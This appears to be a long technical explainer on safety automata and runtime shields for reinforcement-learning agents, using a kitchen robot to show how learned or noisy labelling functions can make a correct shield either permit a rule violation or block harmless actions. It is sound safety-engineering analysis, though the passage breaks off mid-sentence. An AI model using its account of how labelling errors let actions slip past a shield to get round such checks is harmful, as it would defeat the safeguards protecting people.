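# Detecting a safety automaton's propositions in a new environment with learned or noisy labelling functions

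## What does a safety automaton need to know about its environment?

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks whether an agent has broken a rule. Engineers use such automata to constrain agents whose decisions they cannot verify directly, especially robots and programs that learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). The automaton's only input at each time step is the set of statements that are true at that moment, such as "the gripper is touching raw meat" or "a person is near". Another component has to supply that set, and an automaton learned in one environment works in another only if that component works there too.

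The vocabulary comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from models of them. An *atomic proposition* is a yes-or-no statement about the current situation. If P is the set of propositions and S is the set of states the environment can be in, a *labelling function* L: S → 2^P maps each state to the set of propositions that hold in it, called the state's *label* (2^P is the set of all subsets of P). An agent that passes through states x₁, x₂, x₃ produces a *trace* of labels L(x₁), L(x₂), L(x₃), which the automaton reads. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an underwater robot with the propositions shipwreck, fish and coral reefs. The label is {fish} in a cell with a school of fish and the empty set, ∅, in open water.

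The automaton consists of a finite set Q of states, a starting state, and a transition function δ: Q × 2^P → Q that gives the next state for each current state and label. One of the states is the violation state, and no transition leads out of it. A single permanent state is enough because any trace that breaks a safety rule has a finite beginning that already breaks it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. "Eventually reach the charging station" is not a safety rule, since no finite trace can refute it.

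### A rule for a kitchen robot

Suppose a kitchen robot has learned the rule "after touching raw meat (m), do not touch salad (s) until washed (w)". The rule's propositions are m, s and w. Assume at most one is true at any step, so only four labels can occur instead of eight. The automaton needs three states, and the table gives the next state for each label.

| Current state | ∅ | {m} | {s} | {w} |
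|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | contaminated | clean | clean |
| contaminated | contaminated | contaminated | violation | clean |
| violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |

Suppose the automaton starts in clean and reads the trace ∅, {m}, ∅, {w}, {s}, {m}, {s}. The first label changes nothing. The second moves the automaton to contaminated, where it remains through the third. Washing at step four returns it to clean, so the salad at step five is harmless. The robot then touches meat again and goes to the salad without washing, which moves the automaton to violation. The labels at steps five and seven are identical, so only the automaton's remembered state distinguishes the safe step from the violation.

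Such a table can be learned instead of written by hand. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) recovered a rule of this shape from one or two demonstrations in a grid world: the agent must visit a drying tile between a water tile and a recharging tile. Its algorithm proposes a small automaton and looks for a path that would make the demonstrator's behaviour surprising if the proposal were right (here, the short cut from the water to the charger). It then marks that path as a negative example and searches again. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) had earlier searched for the most probable rule in a large pool of candidates. Watanabe and colleagues build a tree of the demonstrated traces and merge compatible nodes only if they agree on the state of a safety automaton that a person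 has already supplied. Feedback can supplement or replace demonstrations. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) has a large language model answer whether given sequences belong to the task, while *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) and *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) add comparisons between sequences, which people often find easy to make. If a task includes avoiding lava but the workspace contains none, demonstrations there cannot reveal that part of the task.

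### From the automaton to a shield

By the time the automaton reaches violation, the salad is already contaminated. A *shield* is a runtime component that prevents violations by blocking or replacing actions that could lead to them. It also needs a model of what each action can cause in the current kitchen.

Suppose the new kitchen has five gripper positions: the bench, the meat tray, the salad bowl, the sink, and a narrow shelf just above the bowl. From the bench, the robot can wait or reach for any of the other four. From each of those, it can only withdraw to the bench. Withdrawal always succeeds except at the shelf, where the gripper sometimes slips into the bowl. The labels are {m} at the tray, {s} at the bowl, {w} at the sink, and ∅ at the bench and the shelf.

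The *product* pairs every position with every automaton state, which gives fifteen pairs. When the robot moves from position x to position x′ while the automaton is in state q, the pair changes as follows:

(x, q) → (x′, δ(q, L(x′)))

The automaton reads the label of the position the robot arrives at, as in the product that Watanabe and colleagues construct. From (bench, clean), reaching for the tray leads to (tray, contaminated), and withdrawing then leads to (bench, contaminated). Each pair contains everything about the past that the rule depends on.

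The shield's designer now works backwards. The set of dangerous pairs starts with the five that contain violation. To these the algorithm adds every pair from which, whatever the robot does, the environment may respond with a move into the set, and it repeats the step until nothing changes. In this kitchen the first round adds (shelf, contaminated), because the only action available there may end in the bowl. It does not add (bench, contaminated), since a robot on the bench can still go to the sink. The second round adds nothing. The nine pairs left over form the *winning region* W, a term from game theory that fits because the procedure treats the environment as an opponent. The permitted actions are then

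permitted(x, q) = {a : (x′, δ(q, L(x′))) ∈ W for every x′ that may follow x under action a}.

On the bench in the clean state, the robot may take any of the five actions. On the bench in the contaminated state, it may only wait, return to the tray or go to the sink. The shield blocks the bowl because the contaminated gripper would touch the salad there. It also blocks the shelf because the robot could not be sure of leaving it without touching the salad, even though a gripper on the shelf touches nothing and breaks no rule.

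*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this kind of construction from earlier work on reactive systems to reinforcement learning. The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by overriding an unsafe choice. Their example of the look-ahead is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, outflow is between 0 and 1, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Solving a product game of 602 states yields a shield that blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could fill the tank.

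### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that every trace the environment, learner and shield can jointly produce satisfies the safety automaton, and that the shield always permits at least one action, so it never reaches a *stuck state* where every action is blocked. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the history so far, that action would leave a non-zero probability of violation whatever the learner did afterwards. Minimal interference is defined relative to the model rather than the real environment. With the tank at about 3 litres, the shield forbids closing the valve, even though the real outflow might be zero and the tank might never run dry.

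The model need not be exact. It can omit everything irrelevant to the rule, and it can allow behaviour that never occurs, though the shield may then block some actions unnecessarily. But it must not exclude behaviour that does occur. If the environment departs from the model, the construction treats the game as won by the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such cases into a single "paradise" state, in which the shield has no grounds for blocking anything. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the automaton cannot reach its violation state unless the environment has already departed from the model.

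The assumption about labels is easier to miss because it is part of the theorem's statement. Correctness is defined over the sequence f(x₀), a₀, f(x₁), a₁ and so on, where the a's are actions and f is the "observer function", which plays the role of L. The proof therefore guarantees only that the labels obey the rule. If f returns ∅ while the gripper is in the lettuce, the theorem still holds even though the lettuce is contaminated. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, acknowledges that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

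The early experiments did not test this assumption. In the driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, a program uses the simulated car's coordinates to compute which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shield takes the result as input. Synthesis took two seconds and the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. This is good evidence that shields work when the labels are perfect. Current software still needs the same two inputs. The Python library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) automates most of the work, but the user must provide a symbolic model of the environment and a function that translates observations into states of that model. In the simplest case, the function copies the agent's coordinates. There has been more progress on the model than on the labels.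 *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points to "dynamic shielding", which learns an approximate safety model while the agent trains, but errors in the labels would carry over into a model learned from them.

### Labels for states that have not occurred

A shield uses labels for two purposes. It needs the label of the current state to track what has happened, which in the kitchen means knowing whether the robot is clean or contaminated. It also needs L(x′) for every possible next state x′, to predict which action would make a proposition true. A touch sensor that recognised salad infallibly on contact would be ideal for tracking but useless for prediction, because if the gripper were contaminated, the sensor would first report s at the moment of the violation.

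An image classifier has a similar limitation. It needs an image to label, and there is no image yet of a state the robot has not entered. To predict which propositions will hold, the designer must either label the model's states in advance (for example, with a map showing that the bowl at a certain position contains salad) or train a predictor that estimates from the current image and a proposed action which propositions the action would make true.

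The difference is easy to miss in the published constructions because a finite model comes already labelled. Watanabe and colleagues look up the successor's label in a game graph where every state has one. Alshiekh and colleagues use an observer function to label the current state and a separate automaton, the model of the environment, to encode which labels can follow which actions. Pranger and Könighofer also separate the two parts. Their translation function locates the agent at every step, while the unsafe states are marked in the model file and used in the calculation once, before training begins. In a new kitchen the two parts can fail independently. For example, the gripper may detect every touch correctly while the map still shows the salad bowl where it stood yesterday.

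### The same rule in a new kitchen

A new environment has its own set of states S′ and needs its own labelling function L′: S′ → 2^P. The automaton stays the same because its input is a subset of P in both environments. This separation is a major reason to learn automata. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues contrast it with learned reward functions, where a small change to the workspace, such as moving the goal, can change the task that the same reward encodes.

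Watanabe and colleagues tested this separation. From 1,000 sampled traces, they learned an automaton for the underwater task, in which the robot must visit the fish and the shipwreck in either order, preferably the wreck first, and avoid coral. They then moved the fish into the robot's path to the wreck. With the same automaton and an updated model, their planner sent the robot to the fish first, which the task allows. The test changed the layout of a grid whose labels were exact by construction, so it shows that the rule transfers when the labels are correct.

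Real kitchens differ in more than layout. In a new kitchen, the sink may be a plastic basin instead of a steel one, and a ceiling camera may replace the camera on the robot's wrist. Either change can make a detector that worked in the first kitchen fail, even though "washed" still means the same thing.

Sometimes a proposition's meaning also changes between kitchens. Someone has to decide whether m covers raw fish or raw egg, and whether a change of gloves counts as w. If the first kitchen never handled eggs, its demonstrations could not show whether m covers them, just as an agent cannot learn to avoid lava in a workspace without any. If the designers of the new kitchen leave eggs out of m, the automaton will stay in the clean state while the robot goes from cracked eggs to the salad, even if the detector for m is flawless.

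## Where do the detectors for a new environment come from?

After the designers of the new kitchen decide whether m covers eggs, they still need detectors for m, s and w that run at every step. They can write the detectors as code, write them as formulas over sensor readings, train them on human-labelled examples, use a general-purpose vision model, or train them through the automaton. The table compares what each option requires.

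| Source of the detector | Labels from the new environment | Access | What the designers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code over internal state | None | The environment's internal variables, usually in a simulator | The code's definition of each proposition |
| Formulas over observations | None if an engineer writes them; rewards if an algorithm learns them | Numerical readings such as positions and forces | The sensors and the thresholds |
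| Training on labelled recordings | Examples of every proposition, true and false | Recordings, and people to label them | That later images resemble the recordings |
| Vision-language model | Two reference images per proposition, plus a labelled sample to measure errors | Images and a written description of the scene | The model's reading of an unfamiliar scene |
| Training through the automaton | The outcomes of whole episodes | Images and the automaton | That the outcomes pin down what each proposition means |

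Nearly all the evidence comes from work on *reward machines*. A reward machine reads labels exactly as a safety automaton does, but its transitions give out rewards. Methods for producing labels therefore carry over without change. However, a wrong label in a shield can let a harmful action through, whereas in a reward machine it spoils a little of the training signal.

### Code and formulas

In a simulator, the labelling function can be a few lines of code. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to turn a written task and a picture of the environment into a reward machine, and builds the labelling function from the environment's source code. Alshiekh and colleagues' driving shield also got its labels from code. In a simulated kitchen, the code for m might return true whenever the gripper overlaps an object of type "raw meat". Such code needs no training, and an engineer can find its errors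 by reading it, because they are ordinary programming errors, such as a list of meats that omits sausages.

A real kitchen has no variable that stores what the gripper is touching. Code of this kind is still useful there indirectly, because in a simulator it can supply as many true labels as needed to train an image detector, provided the simulated images look enough like the real ones.

A real robot has some numbers available, such as joint positions and contact forces. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) drop the labelling function and put formulas over such numbers directly on the machine's transitions. Each formula, called a *guard*, is written in linear arithmetic over the current observation, and the machine takes the transition whose guard is true. In their running example, a robot must visit one inner office, then another, then return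 to its start. An ordinary reward machine would need a label for each place, but the symbolic version can use guards on the robot's position instead, such as one requiring both coordinates to lie between 5 and 6.

An algorithm can also learn the guards. It starts with a one-state machine, compares the machine's rewards with those the environment gives, and stores every episode on which they disagree. A constraint solver then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces all the stored episodes, filling in the unknown numbers in templates such as b₁ ≤ x < b₂. On a continuous version of the office floor, the learned edges of the first office were within about 0.002 units of the true ones, and the agent still performed well. When Krug and Neider supplied the guards by hand, training went exactly as it did with an ordinary reward machine and equivalent labels, as they had predicted, since the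 two formulations then describe the same rewards. The result confirms that guards can replace labels where each proposition is a simple function of measured variables, as it was in both test environments, the office floor and a modified version of the Mountain Car control problem.

For the kitchen, w might become "the gripper is inside the sink and the tap flow exceeds 2 litres per minute". A food inspector could read that formula and dispute the 2-litre threshold. But m has no such formula, because no threshold on position or force separates raw chicken from cooked chicken. A formula over thousands of pixel values would be no easier to inspect than a neural network.

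Putting the formulas in the transition guards also ties the automaton to one room's coordinates, so moving the sink means editing the automaton. The designers can avoid this by leaving m, s and w in the automaton and using the formulas only to define the new labelling function L′. Then only the formulas have to change for a new kitchen.

### Labels from people

The most direct way to get a detector for m is to train a neural network on many images that someone has labelled with whether m holds. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) builds on this idea. It uses a small set of recorded trajectories to learn the meaning of each symbol separately, then combines the symbols into tasks using the logic of the reward machine. The same detectors therefore work for every task that uses those symbols, including tasks nobody had in mind when collecting the data. In the experiments, this approach did better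 than learning the link between language and behaviour end to end, especially on new tasks.

That property suits a library of safety automata. If the kitchen later adopts a second rule, such as "do not touch cooked food after raw meat until washed", it needs a new detector only for cooked food. But the labels are made by hand for one environment, so changing the camera may mean labelling everything again.

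Collecting enough positive examples takes longer when a proposition is rare. In one of the simulated environments described below, each proposition held in between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent of frames, so someone labelling 1,000 frames at random would find about ten positive examples of each. Contact with raw meat may be as rare in a kitchen that mostly makes sandwiches. A sensible annotator would select the relevant episodes deliberately, but the training set would then no longer reflect how often m occurs.

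### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Because it was trained on a very large collection of both, it may recognise raw meat in a kitchen it has never seen, with no further training, which is called *zero-shot* use. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, built a complete labelling pipeline on such a model, Gemma-4-31B, and measured its mistakes for each proposition.

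In the pipeline's first stage, a language model reads the task descriptions and writes a list of propositions and a reward machine for each task. The machine was equivalent to one written by an expert in 114 of 120 trials and malformed in the other six. Designers who already have a safety automaton can skip this stage, since the automaton determines the propositions. The policy experiments used propositions and reward machines written by experts rather than by the language model.

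Next, the vision-language model labels stored episodes. Each query describes the scene, asks about one proposition, and shows two reference frames, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. The episode's frames follow in order. The model must briefly describe the visual evidence before labelling each frame 0 or 1. For the kitchen, the question might be "Is the gripper touching raw meat, poultry or fish?", with one reference frame showing the gripper on a chicken breast and the other showing it hovering above.

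Querying a large model at every step of a robot's operation would be too slow and expensive, so in the last stage, called *distillation*, a small neural network learns to reproduce the large model's labels from shrunken images. This network does the labelling when the agent acts. The one-time labelling of the propositions took roughly 30 to 125 GPU-hours per environment.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the pipeline in three simulated domains:

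- GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with coloured circles and triangles. The propositions describe the object the agent is standing on. The stored data consist of 1,000 episodes, and the model labelled every frame.
- OGBench-Scene has a robot arm, a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. The stored data contain a million transitions. The model labelled every tenth frame, and the rest of the labels came from interpolation.
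- MiniWorld-Pickup is a room seen from the agent's viewpoint, where the agent picks up boxes and balls. The propositions are events, such as "a red object was just picked up".

For the last of these, the model instead received a whole episode and had to name the frame at which a given object disappeared. The pipeline then moved the answer to the nearest step, within four frames, at which the agent had tried to pick something up. This method works only on recordings because it relies on later frames, where a box that never reappears has probably gone. The distilled network needs just two consecutive frames and can run live. It also looks only at frames where the agent attempts a pickup, so it has few opportunities for false alarms. In a kitchen, a detector could similarly check for m only when the gripper closes or registers a force.

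### How accurate were the labels?

Precision and recall are more informative here than accuracy. *Precision* is the share of positive reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the detector reports. The vision-language model reached 94.5 per cent precision and 98.9 per cent recall on GeoGrid, and 99.0 per cent precision and 97.0 per cent recall on MiniWorld-Pickup. Its results varied much more on OGBench-Scene, the domain most like a kitchen. All figures in the table are percentages of frames.

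| Proposition | How often true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Recall after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Window unlocked | 54.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| Drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| Window fully open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The model missed about 60 per cent of the frames in which the window was fully open. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the other columns, was about 30 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 59.0 per cent, lower than the 63.9 per cent that a detector would have achieved by always answering "no". Yet in the same images, the model identified almost perfectly whether the window was locked. The lock is visible as a red handle, while "fully open" is a matter of degree, and the prompt had to explain that a partly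 open window did not count. Parac, Ardon and colleagues conclude that the method works best for visually unambiguous states. "Touching" is more like "fully open" than "red", because a gripper one centimetre above the chicken looks much like one touching it.

Distillation corrected some errors but not others. It raised precision on GeoGrid from 94.5 to 100.0 per cent and accuracy on the open drawer from 74.6 to 81.7 per cent, but accuracy on the open window fell from 59.0 to 58.3 per cent. This is probably because a small network averages out scattered mistakes but learns consistent ones as though they were correct.

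The scene description also helped produce some of the good figures. It stated that a cube out of sight was inside the drawer, which is true in this simulator and helps explain the 99.3 per cent. A similar statement about raw meat would be false in most kitchens, where meat out of sight may be in the fridge, in the bin or behind the robot. The images also showed the robot's arm as transparent, so it hid less than a real arm would.

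### What the errors did to the tasks

With labels from the vision-language model, the agents' success rate was within 0.02 of the rate with true labels on eleven of the twelve tasks. One of these tasks was opening both the drawer and the window, where the success rate was 0.98 despite the poor window detector. On the twelfth task, closing the drawer and window and then locking both, the success rate fell from 0.97 with true labels to 0.53.

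Part of this resilience comes from an automaton-state belief, which holds a probability for each state of the machine. When the agents treated every label as correct, success at opening the drawer and window fell to 0.59, and success at closing and locking fell to 0.16. The learning algorithm also mattered. A different one, trained with the same faulty labels, reached 0.92 on closing and locking, though it did worse than the original on the two tasks with the cube. Task success is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a detector. A policy can learn to open a window from rewards that are right on average over a million transitions, but a shield has to judge each action immediately, using the current label.

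Parac, Ardon and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to a shield's situation. On GeoGrid, they flipped each true label with a fixed probability and tracked the machine's state from the corrupted labels. One task required the agent to visit a red, a blue and a green object while avoiding triangles. Flipping 0.5 per cent of the labels put the machine into a wrong state in 11 per cent of that task's episodes, rising to 37 per cent of episodes when 2 per cent of labels were flipped and 64 per cent when 5 per cent were. When the labels were treated as correct, success fell from 0.95 to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.42 at these three error rates. On this evidence, a detector with 98 per cent accuracy on each proposition would put the machine into a wrong state in more than a third of episodes.

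The vision-language model reduces human labelling but does not eliminate it. On GeoGrid, agents that learned by interacting with the environment did as well with a network distilled from the model's labels as with one distilled from true labels, so manual labelling would not have helped them. But someone still has to supply a true and a false reference frame for each proposition. Computing the belief also requires each detector's rates of correct detection and false alarm. In the experiments, these rates came from comparing the detector's output with ground-truth labels on a set of trajectories. A simulator provides those labels automatically, but in a real kitchen a person would have to watch the recordings and label them. Without this comparison, nobody would have learned that the window detector was worse than always answering "no".

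### Training through the automaton

With a known automaton, one can train an image classifier without labelled images, using only records of whether each episode ended in a violation. For example, if the automaton forbids salad after meat and a violation follows two images, the first probably showed meat and the second salad. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) makes the automaton differentiable, so that training can use errors in the predicted outcome to correct the classifier.

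The construction replaces definite labels and states with probabilities. For each image, the classifier gives a probability to every possible label. Each label i has a matrix Mᵢ, with a 1 wherever the automaton moves from one state to another on that label and a 0 elsewhere. If pₜ(i) is the probability of label i at time t, and qₜ is the row of probabilities over the automaton's states, then

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) · qₜ₋₁Mᵢ

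Another matrix turns the state probabilities into probabilities for each possible reward. Training compares these with the rewards the environment gave and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the difference, while keeping the automaton's matrices fixed.

For example, the kitchen rule has the states clean, contaminated and violation, and it starts in clean, so q₀ = (1, 0, 0). Suppose an untrained classifier gives the first image a probability of 0.3 for {m} and the second image a probability of 0.4 for {s}. After the first image, q₁ = (0.7, 0.3, 0). A violation at the second image requires contamination followed by salad, so its predicted probability is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the episode did end in a violation, the error is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. The derivative of this error is −1/0.3 ≈ −3.3 with respect to the probability of {m} and −1/0.4 = −2.5 with respect to that of {s}, so training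 strongly increases both probabilities. Over many episodes, this can produce working detectors for meat and salad even though nobody labelled an image of either.

If the episode was safe, the error is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. The derivative with respect to the probability of {m} is 0.4/0.88 ≈ 0.45, which pushes that probability down about a seventh as strongly as a violation pushes it up. A safe episode carries much less information than a violation, and a classifier that reports nothing can fit much of that information.

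### Several meanings can fit the same outcomes

Suppose the designers know that the bench has the label ∅ but don't know the labels of the tray, the bowl and the sink. Each of these three could be labelled ∅, {m}, {s} or {w}, so there are 4³ = 64 possible assignments, or *groundings*. The records contain two episodes, both safe. In one, the gripper visited the tray, then the sink, then the bowl. In the other, it visited the bowl, then the tray.

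The safe episodes rule out only the 13 groundings under which the automaton would have reported a violation. The other 51 fit the records. One assigns ∅ to everything. Another gives the tray {w} and the sink ∅, so that touching raw meat counts as washing. Of the 51, only the correct grounding would make the automaton report a violation if the robot went straight from the tray to the bowl, so a shield that relied on any of the other 50 would allow the move that the rule is meant to prevent.

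Adding a single episode in which the gripper went from the tray to the bowl and someone recorded a violation reduces the 51 candidates to one. The gripper starts clean, so only {m} followed by {s} can produce a violation, and the tray must be {m} and the bowl {s}. The visit to the sink prevented a violation in the earlier episode, so the sink must be {w}.

This is a problem for safety, because a kitchen with good precautions has few violations to learn from. More safe episodes help only a little, since no number of them would exclude the grounding that assigns ∅ everywhere. To train a detector this way, designers would have to stage violations with harmless substitutes, such as dyed gel for meat juice, or simulate them, and then trust that the detector transfers to real violations.

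Real images allow more errors than three fixed positions do. If the tap was running during every recorded visit to the sink, a classifier that learned "over the sink" instead of "washed" would still match every recorded outcome. It would then treat a gripper as washed after it had only passed over a dry basin.

A wrong grounding that still fits the data is called a *reasoning shortcut*. Umili and colleagues study the shortcuts that no amount of data could remove because they follow from the automaton alone. If the task is to visit a pickaxe, a pool of lava and a door in any order, swapping the names "lava" and "door" changes no outcome. The tasks in their experiments used five symbols, which can be renamed in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways. Including the correct naming, an average of 27.3 renamings preserved every outcome for tasks about visiting items, and 6 for tasks that also required avoiding some.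 Their algorithm for finding these renamings took under a second on average, while checking every renaming took around seven minutes.

The reasoning that singled out the correct grounding above also shows that the kitchen rule has no such shortcut. These shortcuts cannot harm the rule they come from, because they give the right verdict on every possible trace. The only shortcuts that threaten the original rule are those that more varied data would have removed. But shortcuts that are harmless for the original rule become dangerous when a detector is reused for a second rule. For example, a classifier that confuses lava with doors always gives the right verdict for "visit both" but fails at "never touch lava".

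### The experiments with learned groundings

Umili and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds modelled on Minecraft. In one version the agent received its coordinates, and in another a 64 × 64 colour image. It was given the automaton but not told what any item looked like. As it explored, it recorded sequences of observations and rewards, and periodically retrained the classifier on them. Over five runs per task, it earned more reward than an agent using a recurrent neural network, which was given no information about the task's structure, and nearly as much as one using an ordinary reward machine with perfect labels.

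That success depended on detailed feedback. Rewarding only task completion was not very effective, because a failed episode gave no feedback and a successful one showed only that the last item visited was one of three. Umili and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent according to how near the automaton was to completion, which distinguished four groups among the eight states in their example. A safety automaton that outputs only "violation" or "no violation" distinguishes two groups, and the clean and contaminated states fall into the same one. An outside check for contamination, such as a surface swab after a sample of episodes, would separate them, though it would amount to labelling some of the data.

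In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learned the automaton together with the classifier. They gave the model the correct number of symbols, five, and either 5 or 30 automaton states, and again ran each task five times. The number of states made little difference, and the method generally beat recurrent networks. Its largest advantage came on tasks that included items to avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to violations bringing immediate, unambiguous and frequent penalties. This agrees with the count of groundings in the kitchen, where one violation ruled out most of the candidates. If they are right, the result may not carry over to a kitchen robot, which should not touch salad with a contaminated gripper even a few times, whereas an untrained agent in a grid world can walk into lava thousands of times.

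The fully learnable version doesn't help to transfer an existing rule either. Its symbols are numbered network outputs, with no guarantee that output 3 corresponds to m, so an automaton from the first kitchen can't use them as its inputs. Keeping that automaton fixed, as in the 2024 method, at least forces the outputs to play the roles of m, s and w in the rule.

### Labels for states the agent has only imagined

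These detectors label observations that already exist, but a shield must also label the states an action might lead to. Code and position formulas can label those states if the environment model predicts the variables they use. Image detectors need a predicted image or something equivalent.

A detector can be a classifier trained on the latent states of a *world model*. A world model is a neural network, trained on the agent's experience, that compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a *latent state* and predicts the next latent state for any proposed action. The classifier can therefore label predicted states as well as observed ones. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, Gonzalez Leon and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced a shield of this kind, called *latent shielding*. During training, the environment has to report at each step whether the agent has violated the rule,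 but nobody has to write a model of the environment, as earlier shields required.

Slides from a later talk on the method describe the procedure. The world model simulates a fixed number of futures from the current latent state. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's own policy plus some random noise. A classifier predicts violations in these futures. If the estimated probability of a violation is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safer action. An earlier method looked ahead using the game's own emulator, so latent shielding replaces both exact prediction and exact labelling with learned approximations.

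The slides also list the drawbacks. The world model's errors compound as it looks further ahead, which limits the shield to fairly short horizons. An inaccurate model also tends to predict too many violations, so the shield prevents the agent from exploring the states that would correct the model. To address this, the researchers introduced the shield gradually, either switching it off at random early in training or enabling it only after a set number of episodes. That is reasonable in a simulator, but in a kitchen the agent would be running without protection when it is least competent.

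The classifier in this scheme predicts only "safe" or "unsafe", which merges the labels and the rule into a single output. A follow-up on Atari games does the same with fairly complex rules. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player may surface only with low oxygen and a diver aboard, with very low oxygen, or with six divers aboard. If one clause changes, the predictor must be retrained. Using a separate predictor for each proposition and running the automaton on their outputs over the imagined future would avoid this and preserve the main benefit of a transferable rule. The Atari work also assumes perfect state labels, and the slides list noisy sensors as future work.

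The latent state has to contain the evidence for whatever the classifier predicts. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies this as a central assumption of safe control in latent space and shows that controllers can become unsafe when it fails. Evidence of contamination, for example, can be missing because a gripper that touched raw chicken a minute ago may look clean. The automaton removes part of this difficulty by recording the contact, so the latent state needs to show only whether the gripper is touching meat now. But if the robot's arm blocks the camera's view when contact occurs, the label for that moment will be ∅, and every future the shield simulates from there will start with the gripper marked as clean.

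## How does a wrong label make a correct shield unsafe or obstructive?

If the detector misses the gripper touching raw chicken behind the robot's arm, the shield lets the contaminated gripper reach for the salad, even though every other component has worked as designed. If the detector instead reports {m} when the gripper has touched nothing, the shield keeps a clean robot away from the salad until it washes. Whether an error causes harm or delay depends on both the type of error and the proposition's role in the automaton.

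### Six errors in the kitchen

The detectors can miss or falsely report each of the three propositions, which makes six possible errors. The table shows each error in the automaton state where it makes a difference. The automaton reaches the true state by reading the true label and the tracked state by reading the reported label.

| Error | State before | True state after | Tracked state after | Effect |
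|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed m | clean | contaminated | clean | Shield permits salad after meat |
| False w | contaminated | contaminated | clean | Shield permits salad after meat |
| Missed s | contaminated | violation | contaminated | Violation goes unnoticed, or the shield permits it |
| False m | clean | clean | contaminated | Shield blocks the bowl and the shelf |
| Missed w | contaminated | clean | contaminated | Shield blocks the bowl and the shelf |
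| False s | contaminated | contaminated | violation | Shield blocks every action |

In the other non-violation state, none of these errors changes the tracked state. For example, missing a second contact with meat has no effect because the gripper is already contaminated.

The shield uses s mainly for prediction, so a touch sensor that misses s only hides a violation that has already happened. The preventable harm comes from a map that misses s. If the map labels the bowl's position ∅, the shield calculates that the robot can go there and remain in the contaminated state, so it permits the move. A false s in the map is comparatively mild because it only keeps a contaminated robot out of one harmless position. A false s from the sensor, however, puts the automaton into the violation state, where the shield permits no actions.

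A false m can also stop the robot completely. Suppose a clean gripper is on the narrow shelf above the bowl when the detector reports {m}. The tracked pair becomes (shelf, contaminated), which lies outside the winning region, so the shield blocks even withdrawal. The robot is stuck, although it is allowed to touch the salad below. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky, and handing control to a person where possible. Here the warning would be false, but handing over control would still free the robot.

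Separate detectors can also report m and w together. The kitchen automaton has no transition for that label because its designers assumed that at most one proposition is true at a time. They would have to add a transition, and the cautious choice is one that leads to the contaminated state.

### Which errors are dangerous

Let q be the true automaton state and q̂ the tracked one. At position x, an error is dangerous if permitted(x, q̂) contains an action that permitted(x, q) does not, and obstructive if it lacks an action that permitted(x, q) contains. On the bench, clean permits five actions, contaminated permits three of those five, and violation permits none. An error that moves the tracked state towards clean is therefore dangerous, and one that moves it towards violation is obstructive.

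Either a missed detection or a false alarm can be dangerous, depending on whether the proposition adds or removes restrictions. Touching meat (m) adds restrictions and washing (w) removes them, so the dangerous errors are missing m and falsely detecting w. For some propositions, the dangerous error changes with the situation. Suppose a robot must not move a hot pan while a person is near, and must not let go of a knife unless a person is there to take it. Missing the person is dangerous while the robot holds the pan, but falsely detecting one is dangerous while it holds the knife. A single detection threshold cannot make the detector cautious in both situations.

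Some labelling errors make the shield both unsafe and obstructive. A robot preparing a nut-free meal may handle prawns but not peanuts, and the reverse holds for a shellfish-free meal. If the labelling function misreads a nut-free order as shellfish-free, the automaton enters the wrong state, and the shield permits peanuts and blocks the harmless prawns.

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the structure matters in an experiment on reward machines. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds, using correct hand-written machines and perfect labels, until the agents succeeded in every episode. They then corrupted each label with a fixed probability, removing one of its propositions or replacing it with a random one. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and looks for a cookie that appears in one of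 two rooms. In SymbolWorld, a sign in the first room shows which symbol to collect and sometimes in which room.

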